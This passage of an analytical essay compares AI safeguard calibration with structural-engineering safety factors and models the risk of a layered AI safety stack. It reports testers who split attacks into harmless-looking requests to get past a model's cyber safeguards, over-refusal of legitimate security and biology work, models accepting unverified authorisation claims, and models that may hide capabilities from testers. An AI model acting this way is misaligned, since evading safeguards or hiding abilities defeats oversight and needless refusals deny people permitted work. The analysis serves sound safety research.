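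Nobody knows which of these is closer, so people who agree about the classifier can still disagree strongly about where to set its threshold. Caution also compounds. If, to be safe, a developer doubles its estimates of the share of harmful requests, the chance that a miss leads to catastrophe, and the size of the catastrophe, the acceptable increase in false alarms becomes eight times as large.

A wide margin is easiest to defend when it prevents permanent harm and the harm from caution is temporary. A pandemic cannot be undone, whereas Anthropic could retrain its classifier two months after launch. Even a complete shutdown can be brief. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a 19-day suspension. Delay still does some lasting damage, since a drug that arrives a year late cannot help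 patients who died waiting. Both kinds of permanent loss belong in R, where the developer can count each once.

Unknown weaknesses are another reason to keep some extra margin. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get past Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. In ten sessions, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, with a weaker model supplying the crucial steps. A wider margin might have stopped some of these requests, but it would also have stopped defenders who needed the same fixes and explanations. Anthropic expects weaker models could have done about as well without Fable 5.1's help.

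Some increases in caution seem to achieve nothing. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of harmless protein-design requests rose from 33% to 77% between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Both versions refused every request in the riskiest group, so no value of R would justify the change on that group. Refusals in a middle group rose slightly, from 91.5% to 96.2%, and the test did not measure resistance to jailbreaks. The trade-off can be far better. When Marshall and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and again in July 2026, its refusals of dangerous questions rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones changed by no more than about 2 percentage points.

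### Letting verified users through

A single filter has to treat a vaccine researcher and an anonymous stranger the same way. Under trusted-access programmes, developers instead check who users are and relax the safeguards for those they approve. Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025. It now also offers the model behind Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, as Claude Mythos 5.1. Life scientists can apply for access through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and in September the company planned to add the model to a similar programme for cybersecurity.

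These programmes can recover much of the professional work that a general filter blocks. The loss calculation also supports them, because vetting lowers the share of requests that are harmful. If that share falls a hundredfold, a given improvement in the miss rate justifies only a hundredth as large a rise in false alarms.

But vetting also introduces errors. Suppose 10,000 genuine researchers and 5 malicious people apply, and the programme accepts 80% of the first group and 10% of the second. It restores access for 8,000 researchers but wrongly rejects 2,000, perhaps because they are students or work outside a recognised institution. There is also a 41% chance that it accepts at least one malicious applicant. That person then faces weaker safeguards on every request, so one vetting error, or one stolen account, can defeat several layers at once.

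The check has to happen outside the conversation, because models handle claims of authority badly. Campbell and colleagues found that models in the cyber-defence competition refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the claim of authorisation from the requests that mentioned it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Anthropic reports the opposite problem in Mythos 5.1, which accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does.

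*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the access tiers. Users of more capable systems would have to identify themselves, and providers would keep records and could withdraw access. This might make the rules more consistent between companies, but the paper has no data on how many people such a system would wrongly admit or exclude.

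### Side effects, measured and suspected

Overcaution may also pull effort towards whichever risks developers measure most cautiously, as uneven estimates did in chemical regulation. For AI companies, this effect has mostly been argued rather than shown. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. On a test of its ability to run influence campaigns, a version of the model without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation, and the company classed the result as inconclusive. Anthropic has responded to doubt with broad blocking in biology but apparently not in manipulation. This contrast alone doesn't show that the company has misdirected its effort, since a pandemic could be far worse than a propaganda campaign.

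The evidence of uneven protection within biology is better. Marshall and colleagues report that, for the four models that refused dangerous questions most reliably, a single theme, whose name they withhold, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous questions the models answered. These models were also among the most likely to refuse harmless questions. Their developers could probably reduce more risk by covering that theme than by widening the margin around subjects they already cover.

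Another worry is that blocked users will switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitors. There is evidence that these models answer dangerous questions, but not that users have switched to them. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions in the test by Marshall and colleagues, although they did not check whether its answers were correct. Marshall and colleagues note that open-weight models are still less capable than the best closed ones but are steadily improving.

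The size of that gap affects how much harm a filter prevents. If 80% of blocked attackers can get equally good help elsewhere, the filter prevents only a fifth of the harm it seems to, and R should be divided by five. If the alternative is much less capable, the filter delays attackers. When legitimate users switch, the developer can no longer see what they do, and Toh and Jain point out that nobody can monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it. Sending blocked questions to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, gives users less reason to leave than refusing to answer would.

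Defenders lose tools when models refuse legitimate security work. Campbell and colleagues found the highest refusal rates in some of the most important defensive work, at 43.8% for securing systems against attack and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. More recently, IBM's Valentina Palmiotti complained that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to cybersecurity, even reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Anthropic sampled real traffic that a language model had judged purely defensive and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of it than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5.

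None of this shows that attackers broke into more systems as a result. Anthropic has also narrowed the block where it thinks defenders benefit most. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which are often all an attacker has. A developer can also allow a doubtful request and monitor what follows. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a scheme that sorts cyber requests into those to allow, monitor or block.

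Finally, staff and officials may start to discount warnings they believe are inflated. Nichols and Zeckhauser predicted this for chemical regulators, and the same effect is plausible for AI but hasn't been demonstrated. A reviewer who handled every alarm in the base-rate example would see about 1,050 harmless requests for each harmful one, and could easily stop looking closely. An automatic filter doesn't get tired, so this risk applies to the layers where people make the decision.

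Officials face a similar problem with risk ratings. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August because recent incidents had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. An official who knows this might read "low" as "very low". But METR's reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the official could be removing a margin that was needed.

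## How structural engineering replaced the single safety factor

An official who lowers an inflated risk rating has to guess how much margin it contains, because nobody recorded it. Structural engineers recorded their margins as safety factors in design codes, but for most of the twentieth century they didn't know how much safety those factors provided. From the late 1960s, they worked out the level of safety their codes implied, chose target levels, and replaced the single factor with several fitted to those targets.

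### One factor for every load

In allowable-stress design, an engineer calculates the stress that the expected loads will cause and keeps it below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the material yields (begins to deform permanently) or breaks. A limit of 60% of the yield stress gives a safety factor of 5/3. In *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history of the reform he led, Ellingwood recalls that these factors were value judgements based on experience and nobody knew what risk of failure they implied.

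American rules let common steel beams reach 66% of the yield stress, but held timber to 20–25% of the short-term strength of small, flawless samples. The National Bureau of Standards, a US government laboratory, reviewed these rules in *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980) and explained that the fractions reflected engineers' feeling for how much each material varies.

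A single safety factor applies equally to all loads, even though engineers can predict some much better than others. They can calculate a roof's own weight quite accurately from its dimensions, but they can't know how much snow will fall on it. Suppose two roofs carry the same snow and meet the same stress limit, but one is heavy concrete and the other is a thin shell. The heavy roof is safer because most of its load is its own weight, which engineers can predict well.

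A single safety factor can fail badly when one load counteracts another. In an example from the National Bureau of Standards, a structure's weight squeezes its base with a stress of 400 pounds per square inch (psi), while the wind pulls on one edge of the base with 500 psi. The net pull is 100 psi. The material can resist a pull of 200 psi, so the safety factor is 2. But if the wind load rises by only 20%, to 600 psi, the net pull reaches 200 psi, the most the material can resist. Engineers have blamed this effect for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

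Overestimating a structure's weight is dangerous when the weight holds the structure down, because the structure seems more stable than it is. Overestimating the baseline is similarly dangerous when testers measure an AI model's uplift, because the uplift seems smaller than it is.

### The reliability index

Engineers needed a measure of safety that included the spread of loads and strengths as well as their averages. They settled on the reliability index, written β. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, a 1981 account of the draft American rules for steel, gives a simple version:

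β = ln(R ÷ Q) ÷ √(V_R² + V_Q²).

R is the mean strength of a structural part and Q is the mean effect of the loads on it, in the same units. V_R and V_Q are the standard deviations of the strength and the load effect, each divided by its mean. A part fails when its actual strength is less than the actual load effect, which makes the logarithm of strength divided by load effect negative. The top of the formula is roughly the average of that logarithm and the bottom is roughly its standard deviation, so β is the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure.

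"Failure" here means that a part reaches a limit state, the point at which it buckles, yields or otherwise stops being useful, even if the building does not collapse.

Two parts can each be twice as strong, on average, as their loads require and still differ greatly in how likely they are to fail. Suppose both have a V_R of 0.13, but V_Q is 0.20 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Then β is 2.9 for the first and 4.2 for the second. If strengths and loads follow lognormal distributions, the chances of failure are about 1 in 550 and 1 in 84,000. An engineer who looked only at the ratio of 2 would miss that the first part is about 150 times as likely to fail.

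The square root in the formula also keeps small allowances from compounding, as it does in the World Health Organization's method for chemicals. Galambos splits the uncertainty in a continuous steel beam's strength into three parts: the accuracy of the theory (a spread of 7%), the strength of the steel (10%) and the dimensions of the finished beam (5%). Combined with the square root, they give a total spread of 13%. Multiplying three separate 95th-percentile allowances would give the beam 44% extra strength, while a single 95th-percentile allowance for the total spread gives 24%.

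### Fitting the factors to a target

Load and resistance factor design replaces the single safety factor with a condition of this form:

φ × strength ≥ γ₁ × first load + γ₂ × second load + …

The resistance factor φ is below 1, and the load factors γ are usually above 1. Strength and loads are nominal values, the ones the code requires designers to use. American concrete rules already had several factors like these, but code writers had chosen them largely by judgement. Replacing one guessed factor with four doesn't by itself make a design safer. In their National Bureau of Standards study, Ellingwood, Galambos and two colleagues provided a way to calculate the factors.

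Engineers began by collecting statistics on loads and strengths. The dead load, a structure's own weight, averaged 5% more than its nominal value, with a spread of 10%. The highest live load expected in 50 years, from people, furniture and goods, matched its nominal value on average, with a spread of 25%. The highest wind load in 50 years averaged only 78% of its nominal value, with a spread of 37%. The nominal wind load was therefore already conservative, while the nominal dead load was slightly too low. Starting from the means removed these hidden differences before engineers added new margins.

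The researchers then calculated β for parts that met the existing codes. These are some of their results for combined dead and live load, with the chance of failure each β would imply on a bell curve.

| Part designed under the old rules | β | Implied chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Brick wall, inspected workmanship | 7.4 | 1 in 15 trillion |
| The same wall, uninspected | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 |
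| Factory-made prestressed concrete beam | 3.6 | 1 in 6,300 |
| Simple steel beam | 3.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Steel bar in tension, yielding | 2.5 | 1 in 160 |
| Concrete beam with minimum shear reinforcement | 2.0 | 1 in 44 |

The ranking is informative, though nobody should take the figure of 1 in 15 trillion literally. All these parts complied with a code that its writers thought safe, and no one had decided that brick walls should be so much safer than steel bars.

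The third task was to choose target values of β. Many common designs had a β near 3 under dead load combined with live load or snow, so the National Bureau of Standards adopted 3.0 for those combinations, which implies a failure chance of about 1 in 740. It chose 2.5 for combinations with wind (1 in 160) and 1.75 for those with earthquakes (1 in 25).

Accepting a higher chance of failure in an earthquake than under ordinary loads seems odd. The researchers also took the lower targets for wind and earthquakes from existing practice, and acknowledged that they could not fully justify them. Simplified calculations might understate how well buildings resist wind, because cladding and neighbouring members share the load. Or the old rules might have been too cautious about ordinary loads, or too lax about wind and earthquakes. The researchers left the profession to decide between these explanations.

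Finally, they solved for the factors. For any given mix of loads, one can calculate the exact strength that produces the target β. But a usable code needs the same few factors for every mix, and these will give slightly too much strength in some cases and too little in others. The researchers looked for the factors that minimised

the sum of p × (exact strength − strength under the code)²,

where p is a weight for how common each mix is. For steel, for instance, they gave the largest weight, 35%, to designs in which the live load is twice the dead load.

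Squaring the difference penalises too much strength as heavily as too little, which is unusual for a safety rule. I think this is the most important design choice in the method, because all the caution goes into setting the target rather than into the fitting.

The calculations gave a factor of about 1.10 on dead load, but the researchers used 1.2 because they doubted the profession would accept one so low. They chose 1.6 for both live load and snow. Each materials group could set its own resistance factor, φ, to reach whatever reliability index, β, it wanted, so a designer combining steel, concrete and timber in one building would use the same load factors throughout.

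For steel, Galambos reports draft resistance factors of 0.85 for beams and 0.65 for bolts in shear. These factors give a β of roughly 3 for members and 4 for connectors such as bolts and welds, so the implied chance of failure is about 40 times lower for a connector than for a member. Engineers had traditionally given connections higher safety factors, and the new rules kept that preference by setting a higher target β for connectors.

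His statistics for a simple steel beam show what the separate factors achieve. Two beams might each carry a total nominal load of 100 units, mostly dead load on one and mostly live load on the other. An existing steel rule multiplied both kinds of load by 1.7.

| | 80 dead, 20 live | 20 dead, 80 live |
|---|---|---|
| Strength required by the single factor | 170 | 170 |
| β and implied chance of failure | 3.5 (1 in 4,100) | 2.5 (1 in 150) |
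| Strength required by the new factors | 151 | 179 |
| β and implied chance of failure | 2.7 (1 in 320) | 2.7 (1 in 280) |

Under the old rule, the second beam was 27 times as likely to fail as the first. The new factors nearly remove the difference by taking 11% off the first beam's strength and adding 5% to the second's. For both beams, β ends up a little under the target of 3.0 because their mixes of dead and live load are extreme. With equal dead and live loads, β is 2.9.

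The first beam is deliberately less safe than before. Ellingwood calls designs with a failure probability well below the target needlessly expensive. A calibrated rule can therefore be used to remove a margin as well as add one, whereas chemical regulators who stacked estimates had no routine way to remove margins.

### Loads that seldom peak together

A building has to withstand its heaviest crowd, deepest snow and strongest wind, but these probably won't occur at the same time. Adding the worst cases together would compound conservative assumptions, much as a chemical assessor does by using an upper bound for every input. Older American codes corrected for this crudely, by raising the allowable stress by a third when the combined loads included wind.

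The National Bureau of Standards instead assumed that one varying load reaches its 50-year peak while the others are near the values they have at an ordinary moment. On average, the live load on a floor at a randomly chosen time is only 24% of the code's basic figure. The recommended combinations for dead load (D), live load (L) and wind (W) include:

- 1.2D + 1.6L, when the live load peaks
- 1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L, when the wind peaks
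- 0.9D − 1.3W, when the wind works against the structure's weight

If each load is 100 units and all act in the same direction, the first combination requires a strength of 280 and the second 300, before the resistance factor. The designer uses the larger value. Applying the full factors to all three loads at once would require 410, which is 37% more than 300, even though the loads will almost never reach those levels together.

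The last combination covers a structure held down by its own weight. It reduces the helpful load and increases the harmful one, so the base from the earlier example would have to resist a pull of 290 psi (1.3 × 500 − 0.9 × 400). Its strength is only 200 psi, so it would fail, although it passed with a safety factor of 2.

### What changed and what stayed the same

The committee behind the American load standard adopted the new factors in 1982. Ellingwood reported about two decades later that they were essentially unchanged. The American steel code followed in 1986, and standards bodies in countries including Australia, Japan and South Africa adopted similar load combinations.

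Engineers still design by looking up a load, multiplying it by a factor and checking it against a strength. They don't calculate probabilities, because the committees did that for them. The National Bureau of Standards wanted the reform to keep designs "essentially the same, in an overall sense", not to make buildings safer overall. It reasoned that codes should change cautiously and that professionals considered most existing designs satisfactory.

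Individual parts could still change a lot. Galambos designs one floor beam, continuous over two spans, by three methods. The elastic allowable-stress method gives a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a β of 5.6. The newer of the two existing methods and the draft rules both give 50 pounds per foot and a β of 3.5. The heavier beam uses 24% more steel and has an implied chance of failure about 20,000 times lower, but engineers already accepted the lighter beam's chance of failure elsewhere.

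Bridge engineers later used the same approach. Lorries load a structure differently from people and furniture, so the factors for buildings would not have suited bridges. A research programme therefore gathered separate statistics for bridges and calibrated new factors. Engineers can repeat the calibration as traffic and materials change, and researchers recalibrated the bridge code in 2017.

### Several margins on one aircraft

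Aircraft designers kept their traditional safety factor and added other precautions. US rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times the limit load, the highest load expected in service. *Structural Safety Measures for Airplanes* (Acar, Kale and colleagues, 2006) equates that factor alone with a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. Structural failures actually occur about once in 100 million flight segments.

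Acar, Kale and Haftka, in *Effects of Error, Variability, Testing and Safety Factors on Aircraft Safety*, modelled a representative piece of aircraft structure to find out where the rest of the safety comes from. When they added conservative material values and certification tests to the factor of 1.5, the calculated failure probability fell to about 1 in 10 million. They suggest that conservative load specifications and redundancy (spare paths for the load if one part breaks) may account for the remaining gap between this figure and the accident rate. The comparison is rough, since the model covers a single part and the accident rate is per flight.

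Conservative material values work like a second safety factor. Designers commonly use a "B-basis" strength, which Acar, Haftka and Kim define in *Effects of Structural Tests on Aircraft Safety* as the value that 90% of the material exceeds, with 95% confidence. Suppose a material's strength follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8% of the mean. After 50 tests on small samples, the B-basis value is typically about 13% below the mean. With unlimited tests it would be 10% below, so about 3 percentage points of the margin compensate for limited data and shrink toward zero as testing continues.

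If strengths, loads and calculation errors together have a spread of 15%, a safety factor of 1.5 gives a β of 2.7 and a failure chance of about 1 in 290. Adding the 13% allowance raises the structure's average strength by 15%, to 1.73 times the limit load. This raises β to 3.6 and makes failure about 26 times less likely, with a chance of about 1 in 7,500.

How much a certification test adds to safety depends on why a structure might be weak. Acar and colleagues distinguish errors, which affect every aircraft of a given model, from variability, which differs between individual aircraft. If engineers have miscalculated a stress, the test aircraft shares the flaw, and loading it to the required level may reveal the mistake. The test would not detect a bad batch of metal used only in another aircraft.

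Suppose 1 new design in 20 has a serious error, and the test breaks 90% of those designs but none of the sound ones. About 1 in 190 of the designs that pass still has a serious error. The test would help far less if weak aircraft were scattered at random through a fleet.

*Comparing Effectiveness of Measures That Improve Aircraft Structural Safety* (2007), by Acar, Kale and Haftka, finds that certification tests work best when errors are large and redundancy works best when they are small. This is probably because a spare load path helps only if it is strong when the first one is weak. If engineers sized both with the same faulty calculation, both will be weak, and the redundancy will add little, as with a second monitor that misses the same attacks as the first.

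The margins also overlap. Acar and colleagues find that certification tests help most when safety factors are low, presumably because a generous factor leaves fewer weak designs for the test to catch. The value of a test therefore depends on earlier design choices, so an engineer can't measure the benefit of each precaution separately and multiply the results.

The 2007 comparison also found that reducing variability improves safety most, provided designers adjust their material values to match, followed by reducing errors, certification testing, and adding an extra load factor. In his doctoral dissertation, *Aircraft Structural Safety*, Acar concludes that certification testing is less effective than even a small reduction in errors. He also finds that basing allowances on actual test results could save weight compared with the usual hidden allowances based on worst cases. These findings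 come from simplified models with assumed error sizes, so the order may differ for a real aircraft, but they suggest that money can improve safety more when spent on understanding a structure than on making it heavier.

Adding measures makes a structure safer, but as the calculated probability of failure falls, the uncertainty in that probability grows. Suppose engineers believe that the total spread is 15% when it is really 17%. For a structure with only the factor of 1.5, the true chance of failure is 2.5 times what they calculated. For one with enough margin to bring the calculated chance down to 1 in 10 million, the true chance is 22 times what they calculated.

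### What the calculated probabilities leave out

Galambos calls the reliability of a calibrated design "notional", meaning that it is useful for comparing designs but does not predict how often they fail. For example, with a β of 3, each member has about a 1 in 740 chance of reaching its limit state in 50 years. A building with 1,000 such members would on average have more than one failure, but real buildings do much better. Members share loads with their neighbours, and one that yields slightly may go unnoticed.

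The simple form of β uses only the means and spreads of load and strength, because engineers seldom know the full distributions. Two parts with the same β can therefore have quite different chances of failure if extreme loads are more common for one of them. This is why code writers have generally preferred to state their targets as values of β rather than as probabilities of failure.

The calculation covers only natural variation, but real failures also have other causes, which Galambos identifies as errors and omissions, such as a designer's mistake or a missing bolt. Suppose such errors add a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure to a part with a β of 3. Strengthening the part until β reaches 4 makes failure from natural variation over 40 times less likely. But the total chance of failure falls only from about 1 in 430 to 1 in 970, unless the extra strength also compensates for the error, so the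 money would probably be better spent on checking the drawings.

Matsumura, Haftka and Kim write in *Contribution of Building-Block Test to Discover Unexpected Failure Modes* that the aircraft accidents that still happen are mainly due to failure modes nobody expected. A larger safety factor on a known load is not designed to deal with those, but testing progressively larger pieces of the structure may uncover some of them.

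The targets have a weaker basis than the mathematics around them. Calibration made similar parts similarly safe, but it did not establish how safe they should be, because the calibrators took the targets from past practice. The rarity of collapses shows that this practice was not too lax, but not whether it was too strict, since an overbuilt structure also stays up. The National Bureau of Standards noted that a more elaborate method could weigh a structure's lifetime costs, but chose a simpler one for the first generation of rules.

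### What made calibration possible

Steel bends under a given load as it did fifty years ago, so old tests remain useful and a factor calibrated in 1980 can still work decades later. Ellingwood observes that even factors set by judgement work well while a technology changes slowly enough for engineers to learn from experience. Engineers turned to probability partly because new materials and methods were arriving too quickly for them to learn that way.

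Engineers had also measured most of the important quantities often enough to estimate a mean and a spread. They could draw on tests of materials and members, surveys of floor loads, and records of extreme winds at 129 airport stations. The coverage was uneven, however. The figures for continuous steel beams rested on 41 tests, and the weights for different load mixes were the researchers' best estimates.

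Having many similar structures helped. Thousands of office floors have similar beams and kinds of load, so researchers could calculate β across a whole class of designs and calibrate against a long record of satisfactory service. A one-off structure would have given them neither a class of similar designs nor such a record.

Wind and snow loads stay the same when engineers strengthen a beam, so statistics gathered before the change still apply. People looking for a way around an AI model's safeguards change their methods when the safeguards change, so earlier statistics about them no longer apply.

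## Calculating the risk of a whole AI safety stack

Structural engineers first described loads and strengths as accurately as they could, then chose a safety target, then worked out the factors that would meet it. An AI developer can work in the same order, even with much worse data. It estimates each quantity as a range, without deliberately erring on the side of caution, and carries the ranges through the chain from attempt to harm. It then adds one margin to the total, so everyone can see how large the margin is.

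### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company expects 100 attempts a year to use its model for a certain kind of serious harm. In 5% of them the model could give decisive help, meaning that the attempt would succeed with the model and fail without it. The monitor misses 5% of harmful attempts, and the access controls, which should keep dangerous abilities away from strangers, fail in 10%. Harm occurs only if the model can help and both safeguards fail, so the central estimate is

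100 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.025 harms a year.

The company is unsure of all four figures. It treats each as the median of an independent lognormal distribution with a σ of 0.7, which puts the 95th percentile at about 3.2 times the median. If each team cautiously reports its 95th percentile, the company will multiply 316 attempts by 15.8%, 15.8% and 31.6%, and estimate 2.5 harms a year.

Alternatively, the company can run a Monte Carlo simulation of the whole chain to get a distribution for the annual risk, then read off whichever figure it needs. If the inputs are lognormal, it can skip the simulation, because their product is also lognormal, with a σ of 0.7 × √4, or 1.4.

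| Figure | Harms a year | Equivalent to one harm every |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.025 | 40 years |
| Mean | 0.067 | 15 years |
| 95th percentile | 0.25 | 4 years |
| Four 95th percentiles multiplied | 2.5 | 5 months |

The stacked estimate is ten times the true 95th percentile, and the chance that the real rate exceeds the stacked estimate is about 1 in 2,000. Suppose the company will accept at most 0.5 harms a year and wants to be 95% sure of staying below that. It would hold the model back if it used the stacked estimate, but release it if it used the full calculation, which puts the 95th percentile at half that limit.

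The full calculation also shows the value of better evidence. If the company measured the access-control failure rate precisely and confirmed that it was 10%, the 95th percentile would fall from 0.25 to 0.18.

### When the two safeguards fail together

All of these results assume that the monitor and the access controls fail independently. Suppose instead that half of the attempts the monitor misses are also attempts in which the access controls fail. This could happen if the company watches vetted customers less closely and attackers steal vetted accounts. The monitor still misses 5% and the access controls still fail in 10%, but both now fail in 2.5% of attempts, compared with 0.5% before. The central estimate becomes

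100 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.125 harms a year.

That is five times the old central estimate and nearly twice the old mean. Even if the company knew the 50% figure exactly, the 95th percentile would be about 0.92, so the model would not meet the limit it had seemed to meet. The company believed there was a 5% chance that the rate was above 0.25, but the chance was 28%. More simulation runs would not have helped, because every run drew the two failure rates separately and multiplied them.

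The overlap also changes which repair is best. If the company halves the monitor's miss rate and half of the remaining misses still coincide with access failures, the risk halves. If it removes the overlap, perhaps by watching vetted customers as closely as everyone else, the risk falls to a fifth, even though neither layer's overall failure rate has improved.

Errors in the estimates can also be correlated, even when the failures themselves aren't. If each pair of errors in the original example has a correlation of 0.3, the median stays at 0.025 but the 95th percentile rises from 0.25 to 0.60, which is also over the limit.

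Modellers know about these problems but mostly leave them out of their models. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts and report that most current models assume independent inputs, usually without justification. They doubt this assumption because an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection, which would make those inputs correlated. They explain that modellers assume independence anyway because five inputs have ten pairs that might be correlated, ten inputs have 45, and guessing each correlation adds uncertainty.

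### Nine models of cyberattacks

The most detailed real calculations concern cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Modellers break a scenario into four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimate each part for a world without useful AI. Experts then estimate how each part would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve certain test problems, and a simulation combines the estimates.

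*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied this to nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. One scenario was ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which attackers lock up a victim's data until the victim pays. For this scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed them, and then revised them. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. Each expert made 50 such estimates per round, one for each of ten quantities at each of five levels of AI ability.

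Murray and colleagues didn't have the time or money to repeat that for the other eight scenarios, so they used simulated experts, copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 given five different professional profiles. On the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But their figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of how much AI raised the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

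The simulation does account for one kind of correlation. Each run takes all its values from a single expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about every step, the run uses high figures throughout. If the modellers had mixed experts across steps, one person's high figures would have partly offset another's low ones, and the range for the total would have been too narrow.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk. In the other two, it unexpectedly fell. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones for the world without AI. Such ranges lower the mean of a skewed quantity even if its median stays the same. For a lognormal quantity, cutting σ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the mean by 31%. A risk can therefore seem to shrink only because the people estimating it express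 more certainty. This is one good reason to follow Murray and colleagues' advice against using their exact numbers for decisions.

The nine models also contain no AI safeguards, which is a bigger gap for assessing a safety stack. They assume that attackers have full use of the AI system, because determined people can usually get around its protections. In the invented example, this is like setting both safeguards' failure rates to 100%, which gives 5 harms a year. Murray and colleagues suggest later adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. That would work if a developer measured this chance on the complete stack. If the developer instead multiplied the layers' separate failure rates, the calculation would again leave out any overlap between the layers.

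The method also leaves out any link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, 10 attackers each succeed 10% of the time, and in the other, 100 attackers each succeed 50% of the time. Multiplying the averages gives 55 × 30%, or 16.5 successes, but the true average is (1 + 50) / 2, or 25.5.

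Murray and colleagues expect one error shared by all the scenarios to outweigh everything else once someone models it. Each scenario's risk estimate starts from test scores, so if testers fail to bring out what a model can do, or the model hides it, all the estimates will be too low.

### How much exposure safeguards would have to remove

Anterola and colleagues, whose comparison of companies' thresholds appeared in July 2026, include the way a developer releases its model. For each of ten routes of attack, they calculate

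expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success.

They add up the extra harm that AI causes across all ten routes and multiply it by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface. It is higher if people can download the model, and lower if the developer restricts access.

They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Under their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would cause $67.9 billion of extra harm a year. They compare this with $1 billion, a figure from a Californian law on frontier AI. To reduce the harm to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of its level under public access. The comparison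 is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total made up largely of many small frauds.

The researchers estimate that ordinary safety filters would leave $39.3 billion of harm a year, while limiting access to vetted customers would leave $0.32 billion. But the exposure factors behind these estimates are guesses. The researchers call the 1.5% factor for vetted access an audit target, and say it is not evidence that any real system achieves it.

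They break the exposure factor down as follows:

exposure = access × retained ability × throughput × detection failure + leakage.

Access is the share of attackers who get in. Retained ability is how much of the model's dangerous ability they can still use, and throughput is how much of that they can use at scale. Leakage covers ways around all of these measures, such as theft of the model. With invented figures, the four factors multiply to 10% × 80% × 50% × 30% = 1.2%, which is below the 1.5% target, but leakage of 0.5% raises the total to 1.7%. If leakage were above 1.5%, no improvement to the other four factors would be enough. Multiplying the four also assumes they are independent, but people who can fool an identity check may also be good at avoiding detection.

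Anterola and colleagues admit that their model is "not conservative across the board". They call an estimate conservative when it may understate harm, the reverse of the term's meaning in safety engineering. They consider their figure for attack volume conservative because AI agents working at machine speed could launch far more attacks than they assume. They also count a gain in attackers' success rates, so not every choice errs low. They assume that AI gives defenders no help, which may overstate harm. If defensive AI removed 75% of the extra harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion and the exposure target would loosen to 3.3%.

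The calculation uses single values, not distributions, so we can't tell how cautious the 1.5% target is. Varying only the cost of cybercrime across its range moves the target from 7.4% to 0.74%. The firmest conclusion, that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of harm a year, holds across that whole range.

Anterola and colleagues list eight phases that an attacker must complete to take over a company's network, and multiplying the estimated chances of success for each phase gives 8.4%. But when the UK's AI Security Institute ran Mythos Preview ten times on a simulated 32-step attack of this kind, the model completed the attack six times. Even the lower end of the 95% interval for that success rate, 26%, is three times the 8.4% estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the phase estimates came from the ransomware scenario, where different steps are hard. The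 researchers used the 60% success rate from the test and didn't resolve the discrepancy. Still, a developer that can test a whole chain learns something it couldn't learn by multiplying separate estimates.

They did not estimate the expected harm from biological weapons because they found the evidence too thin. They do point out that multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack can understate the risk. If an attacker has three independent routes through one step, each with a 10% chance of success, the step succeeds 27% of the time, so an analyst who enters 10% gets a result that is too low.

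### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Most developers set thresholds for a model's capabilities, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable risk. For example, a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) advises companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions about a model.

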